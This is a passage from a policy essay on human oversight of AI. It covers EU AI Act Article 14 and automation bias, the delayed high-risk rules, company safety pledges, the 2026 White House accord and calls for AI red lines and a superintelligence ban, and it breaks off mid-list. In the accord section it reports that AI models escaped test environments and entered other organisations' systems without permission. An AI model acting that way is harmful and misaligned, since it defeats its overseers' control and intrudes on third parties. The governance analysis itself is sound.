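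A recruiter has one working day to review 400 job applications, which leaves 72 seconds for each. A computer program ranks the applicants, and it places a woman who spent four years caring for her father 310th. The recruiter could move her up, but the screen shows a plausible reason for her low score (little recent experience) and 309 people are ahead of her, so the recruiter rejects her.

If a hiring program systematically ranks carers lower, and most carers are women, the pattern appears only when somebody compares hundreds of files. A recruiter who can override any single decision may never see it. Article 14 requires that overseers be able to monitor the system for anomalies, which could include comparing files in this way, but it does not explicitly require such comparisons.

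Even with the figures, the recruiter would need to know what counts as unfair. Providers usually choose a statistical measure of fairness. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), a legal paper that discusses a similar hiring case, argues that because Article 14 aims to protect fundamental rights, an overseer is not bound by that measure and should consider EU non-discrimination law. Courts have applied non-discrimination law according to context and intuition more than statistics, so the recruiter is supposed to anticipate in 72 seconds how a court might rule.

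The applicant can ask the company to explain the program's role and the main elements of its decision. The company might reply that a recruiter made the decision and that the ranking was one of several factors. This could well be true, but it would tell her very little. She could complain to the national authority or sue for discrimination. The logs would record that the recruiter accepted the ranking, but not whether he thought about it. The recruiter's involvement can even make her case harder, because the company can point to him as proof that the program didn't decide.

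### Automation bias

Psychologists distinguish two forms of automation bias. In an omission error, a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert, such as a nurse who overlooks a deteriorating patient when no alarm sounds. In a commission error, a person follows the machine's wrong advice despite other evidence that contradicts it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a 1999 aviation experiment in which people followed automated recommendations that they would not have made themselves, and cross-checked less when the automation was present. In a 2020 experiment, dermatologists became less accurate when they saw a wrong answer from an AI.

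*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Ben Green, 2021) is the classic criticism of oversight rules. Green, at the University of Michigan, collected 41 policies, including laws, bills and guidance documents, on how officials should supervise algorithms. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by machine, as Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation does. Fourteen stressed that officials keep their discretion, and seven required "meaningful" human involvement. Green then compared each approach with research on how people use algorithmic advice.

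An agency can avoid a rule against solely automated decisions by having somebody approve every result. Giving reviewers discretion to overrule the algorithm is a more serious safeguard, but Green found that people are generally poor at judging when an algorithm is wrong. Police officers in London trusted live facial recognition too much, judging its matches correct at three times the actual rate. American judges introduced errors of their own when they used their discretion. They often overrode risk scores that recommended release, and several studies found that they treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

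Requirements for meaningful involvement were not much more effective. The policies required reviewers to have the power to disagree, to understand the algorithm and to weigh all the relevant information. Judges already had the power to disagree. In several experiments, explanations made people trust a recommendation more even when it was wrong. Training reduced automation bias but did not eliminate it. This is a problem for Article 14, which requires only that overseers be able to remain aware of the bias.

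Green's other objection is that oversight rules make bad systems acceptable. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld one man's sentence because the lower court would have imposed it without the score. Green points out that this is contradictory, because there is no reason to use the score if it may not change any sentence, and it can't improve sentencing without changing some.

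Oversight can also shift blame downwards. After police in Detroit arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Yet the chief himself had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and people well above the detective's level had decided to use it.

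Green's evidence bears much less on the power to stop a system than on the power to override a result, because he defined human oversight as judgement at the moment when an algorithm makes a particular prediction. He also studied mainly tools that predict risk, and did not choose his 41 documents at random. But most of the Annex III list concerns the kind of decision about individuals that he studied.

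Newer experiments confirm that biased advice can bias the person who receives it. In 2025 Kyra Wilson and colleagues at the University of Washington asked 528 people to choose among job candidates for 16 occupations, with recommendations from simulated AI systems that favoured certain racial groups. According to the summary in *BiasLab* (2026), participants chose the favoured candidates up to 90% of the time, while people without AI advice selected candidates from all groups at equal rates. The participants were not recruiters filling real vacancies, but they adopted the kind of bias that a human reviewer is supposed to correct.

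An experiment on parole decisions found more encouraging evidence about explanations. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) tested cases that differed in features such as the prisoner's race and sex and how biased the AI was. The main finding was that information about fairness, rather than a general account of how a system works, led to fairer decisions. In the hiring example, this could mean telling the recruiter how the program ranks carers as a group. The experiment measured automation bias by how often participants agreed with the AI, which needs careful interpretation because participants may agree when the AI's advice is good.

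### The conditions for useful oversight

Defenders of oversight reply that many of these studies tested people who had no reason to try. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) supports them. Among the studies it reviewed, nine found automation bias and four did not. Five of the nine recruited workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and asked them about matters in which they had no stake or expertise, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. These workers earn more by finishing quickly. Studies that gave experts a realistic task from their own field found much weaker bias, and all four studies that found no bias were of this type.

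Green acknowledges an evaluation which found that child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, were able to override many of the errors made by an algorithm that helps them decide which reports of neglect to investigate. He also cites experiments in which people used advice better when they had to make a preliminary decision before seeing it. In the hiring example, the recruiter would grade an application before seeing its score, which takes longer but gives him his own opinion to compare with the score.

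Expertise and a real task are not sufficient, though, since the London officers and the American judges were professionals doing their own jobs. A small group of expert studies also can't show how reviewers perform under an ordinary full caseload. The evidence suggests that conscientious experts can catch a machine's mistakes if their employer gives them the time and the means, but that hurried reviewers catch few. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* therefore treats oversight as a matter of organisational design first and interface design second.

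By this standard, the Act does quite well on training and authority, which deployers must ensure, but it sets no minimum time per case and no maximum caseload. It also doesn't require deployers to test whether their reviewers catch errors, for instance by slipping known mistakes into their work. Green proposed stricter requirements for public agencies. Before adopting an algorithm for important decisions, an agency would have to justify its use in writing and provide evidence that the planned oversight works. It could not start using the algorithm until the public had reviewed and approved the case. This would put the burden of proof on the people who choose the system, but it would be slow and difficult to apply to private companies.

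### The delay to December 2027

None of the Act's high-risk duties apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for systems on the Annex III list and a year later for those in regulated products. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, explains that both the appointment of national supervisory authorities and the technical standards for high-risk systems had been late. Businesses also argued that red tape and overlapping rules were holding them back against American and Asian rivals, according to a news report republished by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

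Parliament and governments agreed on a text on 7 May 2026, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) came into force on 27 July. Systems listed in Annex III now have until 2 December 2027 to comply, sixteen months later than planned, and systems in regulated products have until 2 August 2028. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to make those already in use comply. The amendments did not change the wording of Article 14, but they moved machinery out of the Act's main high-risk regime. The Commission must add equivalent requirements to the machinery rules by August 2028.

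Civil society had opposed the package from the start. Amnesty International's *Open Letter*, signed by 40 organisations as the final negotiations approached, called on the EU institutions to reject it, partly because the Commission had produced no impact assessment. In *AI Omnibus*, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) called the delay the most consequential change. Liberties, a European civil-liberties group, warned that people would remain exposed to errors, bias and discrimination for far longer.

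EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint position of nine organisations, makes the most specific criticism. It points out that the delay rewards companies for selling systems early, because a system already on the market by the deadline does not have to comply unless its design changes significantly. The official explanation of the new law strengthens this incentive. If a company has lawfully sold a single unit before the deadline, it may go on selling the same model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design stays the same. If the firm in the hiring example had released its program in November 2027, it could have sold it to private employers for years without a stop button.

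The legislators' argument about standards has some merit, since a provider can hardly prove that people can "effectively" oversee its product if nobody has agreed how to test this. EDRi and its partners answered that the Commission should have supplied guidance and resources instead of reopening the law. Late standards might justify applying the rules later, but not exempting old designs after the standards arrive.

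The omnibus also weakened a general duty to train staff. Companies previously had to ensure a sufficient level of "AI literacy" among people who operate AI for them. Now they must take measures to support its development, but need not guarantee any particular level. EDRi feared that this would leave staff less able to challenge a system's output in areas such as welfare and policing. The damage should be limited for high-risk systems, because the separate duty to appoint competent and trained overseers remains. But that duty does not apply until December 2027, so only the weaker of the two rules is now in force.

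### Override and decommissioning in the OECD and NIST texts

Article 14 covers AI systems in use and provides little guidance on retiring them. Two non-binding texts go further. One is the OECD's AI principles, which gained a clause on override and decommissioning in 2024. The clause calls for mechanisms only "as appropriate" and does not specify who should operate them or who decides that a system risks causing "undue harm", one of its triggers.

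The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* in January 2023. Under the framework, organisations should have mechanisms to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" AI systems whose performance or results are inconsistent with their intended use, and should make sure that the people responsible know their role. A separate item covers decommissioning, which should not create new risks. For example, a hospital that retires its diagnostic software would need another way to read scans.

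NIST's framework is the more practical of the two because it calls for named responsibilities and for mechanisms that an organisation applies, but its trigger for switching a system off is narrower. If an employer wanted its hiring program to penalise career gaps, the program would be working as intended when it rejected carers, so the NIST item would not call for switching it off. The OECD's reference to undue harm would cover this case, as would Article 14, which requires oversight to address risks to fundamental rights even when a deployer uses a system exactly as the provider intended. This requirement will be a legal duty for new high-risk systems on the Annex III list from December 2027, whereas the OECD and NIST texts are not legally binding.

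## Company pledges and the White House accord

The OECD and NIST texts offer general guidance to any organisation, and governments have also asked individual companies for specific promises. Since 2023 the leading AI developers have signed three sets of these pledges, two in Washington and one in Seoul. None creates a legal duty, and the Pro-Human signatories do not accept such self-regulation as a substitute for law.

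### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 President Biden invited Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI to announce the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*. Eight more companies signed in September, including IBM, Nvidia and Palantir, and Apple joined in July 2024.

The companies made eight promises. They would have staff and outsiders attack their models to find dangerous abilities (red-teaming), and share what they learned about risks with governments and each other. They would protect unreleased model weights from theft and reward people who report security flaws. They would also develop ways to mark AI-generated sound and images, publish what their models can and cannot do, research risks to society, and use AI on problems such as climate change and cancer.

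None of the eight promises requires a company to be able to shut a model down. The red-teaming promise includes testing for the danger that a model takes control of other systems, but a company could keep that promise without any plan for stopping a model that failed the test. The promise to protect weights also matters for shutdown, because a developer cannot switch off a stolen copy.

The July text applied only to models more powerful overall than any already released, so it exempted every product the seven companies were then selling. In September the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than the signing company's own best model. The commitments were to last until regulation on the same issues came into force. Biden's executive order on AI has since been rescinded, but nobody has withdrawn the commitments.

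Some safety campaigners welcomed the pledges. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, strongly supported them in *Leading AI Companies Join White House's Voluntary Commitment to Enhance AI Safety* and hoped they would lead to binding ones.

### The Seoul promise

The British and South Korean governments obtained the next set of pledges at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies signed at first, including Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and China's Zhipu AI, according to ETCentric's *Global Technology Companies Sign Pledge to Foster AI Safety*. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) had gained more signatories by February 2025.

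Each company promised to publish a framework explaining how it would measure the risks of its frontier models, which risks it would consider intolerable, and what it would do when a model came close to posing them. The British technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, said that "in the extreme" the companies would not develop or deploy a model at all if they could not sufficiently reduce its risks.

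In this last promise, the signatories committed to deciding whether to go ahead with a model, not to having a technical means of stopping one that is already running. Journalists understandably called it a "kill switch", as the American business channel CNBC did in its headline, since a company might abandon a model halfway through training. But a company could keep the promise for years, release only models that it judged safe, and still be unable to halt an agent that turned out to be dangerous.

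The Seoul text also leaves most of the five questions for a shutdown clause to the company. The developer decides when to stop, and no outsider can order it to. It also sets the threshold that triggers a stop. At that threshold, the developer stops training or withholds a release, but it isn't clear whether it must also withdraw a released model that it later finds too risky. Outsiders can check only what the company publishes or agrees to show them.

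Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who led a scientific report for the summit, told Tech Monitor (2024) that the pledge was an important step but would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures".

### How a safety framework works

Most company frameworks follow the same steps. In a hypothetical example, a developer sets a threshold by deciding that a model would be too dangerous to release without special protection if it could substantially help someone with basic training in biology make a dangerous virus.

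The developer then tests whether a new model has reached the threshold. Virologists write questions about steps that beginners usually get wrong. Volunteers plan the laboratory work, some with the model's help and some with only a search engine. The testers use a version of the model that does not refuse such requests, since a refusal would hide what the model can do. They also have to allow for users later finding better ways to get answers out of it.

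If the volunteers with the model do much better, the framework requires safeguards. The developer might add a second model that blocks dangerous requests, watch for suspicious accounts and tighten security around the weights. Its staff then try to defeat these protections. If they rarely succeed, the developer can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable and release the model.

Executives normally make that decision. At OpenAI, an internal safety group makes a recommendation, the company's leadership decides, and a committee of the board oversees the process. Every earlier step also calls for judgement, including what counts as "substantial" help and how often a safeguard may fail. The people making these judgements work for a company that loses money while it delays a release. A good test result is also ambiguous, because the model may be harmless or the test may be too easy.

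Companies can also rewrite their frameworks. In April 2025 OpenAI added that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. *Time* magazine reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to stop training more powerful models whenever its safety measures fell behind, arguing that it would not help to stop alone while competitors continued. Both companies have a point about competition, but a promise to stop that lapses when others continue is weakest during a race, when the public most needs protection.

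### Whether companies keep their promises

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough check of the 2023 promises. The researchers, from Brown, Harvard and Stanford, broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions based on the exact wording of the White House text, such as whether a company limits access to its model weights to the staff who need it. They searched for answers in what the 16 signatories had published up to the end of 2024, and ignored leaks and press reports. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and question. They agreed on about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

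The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%), and Apple came last with 13%. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 45% for those that signed in September. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence, so the researchers suspect the promises suited the first group's business better.

The average probably overstates the companies' performance a little. They did best on marking AI-generated sound and images, with 92%, but many got full scores because they made no models that generate such content. The scoring was also lenient where the promises were vague. Meta received the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual abuse.

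Companies scored worst on the security of their model weights. Eleven of the 16 showed no evidence for any of the three questions on the subject. The paper gives two averages for this commitment, 17% and 22.9%, but only the lower one can be right. Eleven companies scored nothing and none of the other five got all three points, so the total can't have exceeded ten of the 48 available points, or 21%. The average for rewarding outsiders who report flaws was 34%. Only Google and Inflection showed that they had empowered their trust and safety teams, for example by including them in decisions before a launch. This matters for the frameworks described above because a safety team without authority can only advise.

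A low score does not prove that a company broke its commitments, because the researchers counted silence as a zero and only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything. A company may also have good reasons not to describe how it protects its model weights. A high score shows that a company wrote about its practices, not necessarily that it followed them. The researchers also could not tell how much of this the companies would have done anyway. They recommend that future signatories publish a report, perhaps after six months, on what they did to meet each commitment.

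*MIT Technology Review* asked the seven original signatories about their progress after a year, and six replied. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, the companies had made progress on red-teaming, marking and safety research, but there was less evidence that they shared information or reported publicly. There was a clearer failure over a promise made at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, when four leading developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. Politico found in late April 2024 that three of them had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute that access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024). Less than a month later, the British government announced new promises in Seoul.

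The Seoul pledge to publish a framework is easier to check. By the end of 2025, METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, had counted twelve companies with published frameworks, out of about twenty signatories. METR helped invent such frameworks, so it has some interest in their success, but anyone can repeat the count.

The Future of Life Institute grades companies more severely. Its *AI Safety Index* covers subjects such as risk assessment, safety frameworks and information sharing. The institute collects evidence, partly through a questionnaire to the companies, and a panel of outside experts assigns the grades. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and five other companies, including Meta and xAI, a D or D−. No company scored above a D for its plans to keep control of AI that exceeds human abilities.

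The institute also campaigns for regulation and organised the Pro-Human declaration, so low grades help its case. Experts assign the grades, but the institute chooses the subjects and the panel. The university researchers, who had no campaign to support, also ranked OpenAI, Anthropic and Google above Meta, the only other company in both studies. They were more generous to Meta, giving it 67%, which tied it for fifth place among their 16 companies. The two studies therefore agree fairly well on which of these four companies disclose and do more. Whether the leaders do enough depends on the standard, and keeping the White House promises is a much lower standard than having a credible plan for controlling superintelligence.

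### The case for self-regulation

The most obvious advantage of a pledge is speed. The seven companies could begin keeping their promises on the day they signed. The European Commission proposed the EU's rules for high-risk systems in April 2021, but they will not apply to hiring software until December 2027.

Companies also know more than regulators about their own models. They have the computers, the test results and most of the specialists, and they are usually the first to see a new kind of failure. A legislator who wanted to set a threshold for how much a model can help with biological weapons would have to ask the companies how to measure it.

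Another argument against legislation is that it can lock in bad rules. The White House's July 2023 text named GPT-4, Claude 2 and DALL-E 2 as examples of the current frontier, and all three were soon out of date. Officials had changed the text's scope by September. A legislature would have needed much longer to amend a statute, and companies would have had to obey the outdated version in the meantime. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is already poorly suited to AI agents.

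Wang and colleagues add that voluntary measures let companies try different methods, pursue goals other than avoiding fines, and follow the same practice in countries with different legal systems. They also point out that there is still little evidence on whether voluntary or mandatory rules work better for AI.

These are good arguments for letting companies work out the methods, but weaker ones against imposing any legal duty. A law can require a developer to publish a framework, follow it and admit an inspector, and leave the thresholds to a standard that experts revise every year. Self-regulation also does not solve the problem OpenAI and Anthropic described when they changed their frameworks. A developer willing to stop if its rivals did cannot make them stop. A law could bind them all, at least within one country.

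### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six company leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, after the companies' own failures brought the subject back to the White House. In the preceding months, Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models got onto the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta had also disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their tests. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the accord is not limited to systems that exceed human experts.

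The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Amazon and Microsoft, which signed in both 2023 and 2024, are missing, and so are all developers outside the United States. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that companies training and deploying frontier models should have:

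1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, both in training and in use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should ensure that models do not hack other systems.
2. A team inside the company checks that these controls work and that somebody fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator from outside assesses the controls.
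4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

This structure is more serious than the promises of 2023 because it assigns people to check whether the company does what it says. Banks manage financial risk in a similar way, but law and regulators back their auditors, while the accord adds no legal requirements. Trump told reporters that it was "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". The accord also contains no explicit promise of an off-switch, though a competent auditor would presumably ask how a company stops a model that has started to hack someone.

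The accord included no dates. A government task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, began work in October and told the companies to report rogue behaviour by their models, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). In early December the task force and the companies agreed on a timetable, set out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a plan for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim to" hold a meeting of the board committee.

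Companies are due to hire auditors a month before the standards are due, so an auditor hired in December may have no fixed standard to audit against until the end of January. The company that pays the auditor will also have written the standard. The timetable sets no deadline for finishing the audits. The auditors report to the board, and nothing in the four layers requires a company to publish their reports. The accord therefore improves transparency about risk much more inside the company than outside it.

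Most of the public criticism concerned enforcement. In *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (2026), Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US communications regulator now at Brookings, objected that developers remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. The progressive outlet Truthout called the measure unenforceable. Walker (2026), in Truthout's *Trump Rejects AI Regulation as Tech CEOs Sign Voluntary “Self-Policing” Accord*, reported that a journalist asked Trump who should be held responsible if an AI agent committed a crime. Trump replied that the technology was no longer called AI. *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* (2026), from the progressive outlet Common Dreams, described continuing calls for stronger action.

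The Center for AI Safety, which had strongly supported the 2023 promises, covered the accord in its newsletter (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The same issue reported the launch of Team Human, a public movement that demands an international agreement to slow AI down. In 2023, campaigners could treat voluntary promises as a first step towards law, but by October 2026 some were asking for such an agreement, which no single company could promise.

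The accord's supporters can answer that it leaves the way to legislation open. It states that in time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" (quoted in Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). If the companies set up their teams and audits on time, legislators will have a working model to copy. If not, the public will be able to see which deadlines were missed, unlike in 2023, when the promises had no dates.

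### Company leaders ask for limits

Some developers had asked for federal rules before the accord. *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines a blueprint that OpenAI published in June 2026. Its proposals included writing recent and pending state laws into a federal framework, an approach OpenAI called "reverse federalism".

People close to the accord disagreed about it from the first day. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had called for a slowdown earlier in September, with support from Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk. Amodei signed the accord but told reporters that it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, credited the president's leadership for the companies "accepting responsibility" for safety.

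In a November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei called for laws requiring frontier developers to assess their models' risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside their offices. The government could block risky training, and developers would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause, but the power to block training would give officials a limited shutdown order, covering one of the six acts of switching off described earlier. It would not by itself let them stop a model already in use.

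Axios reported in December that Sacks had called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry bends regulation to its own benefit, for example by supporting rules so expensive that only large firms can follow them. The suspicion is reasonable, since Anthropic can afford in-house evaluators more easily than a new competitor can. But rules that apply only to frontier developers would spare most small firms, and a compulsory wait would set back the leading companies most, including Anthropic. Whether the charge is fair depends on where a law sets its threshold and who helps to set it.

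Voluntary arrangements can favour large companies too. The accord's six signatories agreed to meet regularly to set industry standards, and their smaller rivals are not part of those meetings. In August the White House had reviewed a framework for evaluating AI models with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others, but declined to publish it. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that critics feared Washington was quietly deciding who would get a head start. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress sponsoring a frontier AI bill, argued that oversight belongs in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned". A published law at least lets competitors see the rules and object to them.

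On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and revise them over time, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). A developer could pass a limit only after showing that it had adequate safeguards. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

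Such limits require a way to measure ability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's prediction of the next word is, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely words, so a lower number is better. Perplexity takes little compute to calculate, and it has fallen steadily as models have grown.

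Four days later Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published his company's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and offered to work with OpenAI, but he argued that a limit on perplexity would miss much of what matters, be easy to cheat, and push developers towards more reinforcement learning. This later stage of training, in which developers reward successful solutions, can make a model far more capable without making it better at predicting text. The same difficulty affects the thresholds in company frameworks and any law that copies them, because a developer under pressure will tend to improve whatever the rule does not measure.

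Altman and Brockman's position has come close to the Pro-Human signatories' demand for a prohibition on superintelligence. Both would hold back the most powerful systems until someone has shown that they are safe. The signatories also insist on strong public support, while the OpenAI proposal begins with an agreement among the developers.

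## The 2025 calls for red lines and a superintelligence ban

When Altman and Brockman proposed limits on AI's abilities in November 2026, campaigners had been asking governments for such limits for more than a year. Two short texts from autumn 2025 call for outright prohibitions. The Global Call for AI Red Lines asks states to agree on what AI must never do, and the Statement on Superintelligence calls for a ban on building superintelligence until two conditions are met.

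### The pause letter of March 2023

In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz traces such appeals to March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. The letter called on all developers to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the developers did not stop quickly. More than 30,000 people signed, including Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk. No leading developer announced a pause, no government imposed one, and Musk founded the AI company xAI the same year.

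The 2025 texts address governments instead of developers, and neither sets an expiry date for its prohibitions. A six-month pause, by contrast, can end before anyone has learned to build the next system safely.

### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, announced the call for red lines at the UN General Assembly in September 2025, according to CIVICUS's *Setting clear red lines for AI is not about stifling innovation*. Two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society, run the campaign. More than 200 prominent people supported it at the launch on 22 September. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* website now lists over 300, along with more than 90 organisations. They include the former Irish president Mary Robinson, the economist Joseph Stiglitz and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence.

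Some signatories work for companies that the red lines would bind, including Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jason Clinton, Anthropic's head of information security. Z.ai, the Chinese developer formerly called Zhipu AI, signed as a company, so the supporters are not strictly a civil-society coalition.

The text asks governments to reach an international agreement on red lines, with "robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026. It does not say what the red lines should be. The organisers offer ten examples but endorse none of them, leaving the choice to scientists and diplomats. Six examples restrict how people use AI:

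- giving AI authority over nuclear weapons
- killing with autonomous weapons that lack meaningful human control
- mass surveillance and social scoring
- deceiving people into thinking that they are talking to a human
- producing child sexual abuse material or manipulating children
- manipulating whole populations with superhuman powers of persuasion

The other four concern what a system can do. They would prohibit the uncontrolled release of agents that can disrupt critical infrastructure, and the deployment of systems that help people make weapons of mass destruction. They would also prohibit systems that can copy or significantly improve themselves without permission, and systems that people cannot immediately shut down if they lose meaningful control of them.

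The example about termination adapts and improves on the last clause of the 2018 Universal Guidelines. It forbids developing a system without a working off-switch, whereas the 2018 clause required no preparation. It also avoids the contradiction in the older clause, because operators can lose meaningful control of a system and still be able to terminate it. Read strictly, though, the example would rule out open-weight models. Z.ai, which releases the weights of many of its models, could sign the call comfortably only because signing commits nobody to any particular example.

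The organisers want a treaty with a list of prohibitions, a way to verify compliance and an independent body to oversee it. They hoped that states would endorse the first red lines at a summit in India in February 2026 and refine them at a UN meeting in Geneva in July. By December, a General Assembly resolution or a joint statement by ministers would allow negotiations to begin.

### The governments' response

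By early December 2026 governments had not agreed on any red lines or begun negotiating a treaty. They came closest on 22 September, exactly a year after the launch, when leaders and ministers from 21 countries, together with the European Commission, called for compulsory testing of frontier models before release (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). They also asked UN members to consider a new body that would set standards, verify compliance and bring states together when AI crossed agreed thresholds. These measures cover much of the proposed treaty, but not its list of prohibitions. The United States and China, where companies build most frontier models, did not sign, nor did Britain, France, Japan or India.

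Earlier that month, according to Forkast, all G20 members had endorsed principles that advise against creating new regulators specifically for AI. Germany, Canada and Australia therefore supported both texts within three weeks. A government could reconcile them by arguing that an international body is not a domestic regulator, but supporting both does not suggest much determination.

In November, nine governments and nine companies signed another text, the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026). Britain, France and Japan joined this time, as did Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral AI. The declaration contains no prohibitions, but the developers that signed it promise "fail-safe mechanisms" for stopping any operations "within their control", including during training and when only their own staff use a model. No company pledge made in Washington or Seoul promises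 an off-switch so explicitly. The words "within their control" exclude stolen and downloaded copies. Google, Meta and xAI did not sign.

On 23 November António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, asked states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). A framework finished at the end of that year would miss the campaign's deadline by almost 11 months. The next day he told the Security Council that the work should include common baselines for frontier systems and common methods of checking risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

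Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) had argued in March that rapid global progress might become politically feasible only in a crisis. That possibility is awkward for the campaign, because CeSIA director Charbel-Raphaël Segerie said at the launch that its aim was to prevent irreversible risks rather than react after a major incident (quoted in HOLO's *Global Call for AI Red Lines to End Big Tech Impunity*, 2025). The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 prompted governments to issue statements, but not to negotiate a treaty.

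The organisers have since made a narrower request. In AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), they and a third group urged governments to limit recursive self-improvement. The Asilomar group had wanted "strict safety and control measures" for the same danger nine years earlier.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute launched its second appeal on 22 October 2025. Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* is a single sentence that calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence and sets two conditions for lifting it:

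1. There must be "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably".
2. There must also be "strong public buy-in".

The first signatories included Bengio, his fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, and people with opposing politics. Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, signed alongside Susan Rice, who was President Obama's national security adviser. The Duke of Sussex also joined the call, as reported in Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). Soon after the launch, Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported over 50,000 signatories. The statement's website later showed 71,390 signatures, 5,000 of them from a petition by the campaign group Ekō. In March 2026, the Pro-Human signatories included the same ban among their 33 principles.

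The institute published a poll of Americans alongside the statement. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) reports that 64% of respondents thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. It also reports that 73% supported robust regulation and 5% favoured the current unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, concluded that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". This does not follow, because respondents who did not favour the status quo may want only light regulation or have no opinion. The relevant figure is 64%, which is still a clear majority.

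Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who signed the statement, said that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and merely required adequate safety measures. He is right that the prohibition would end if scientists and the public were satisfied, but it would be permanent if they never were.

### The case for prohibition over shutdown

Supporters of these texts do not oppose off-switches, but they doubt that a switch is enough for the most capable systems. Their reasoning has four premises:

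1. An off-switch can stop only a system that somebody has already built.
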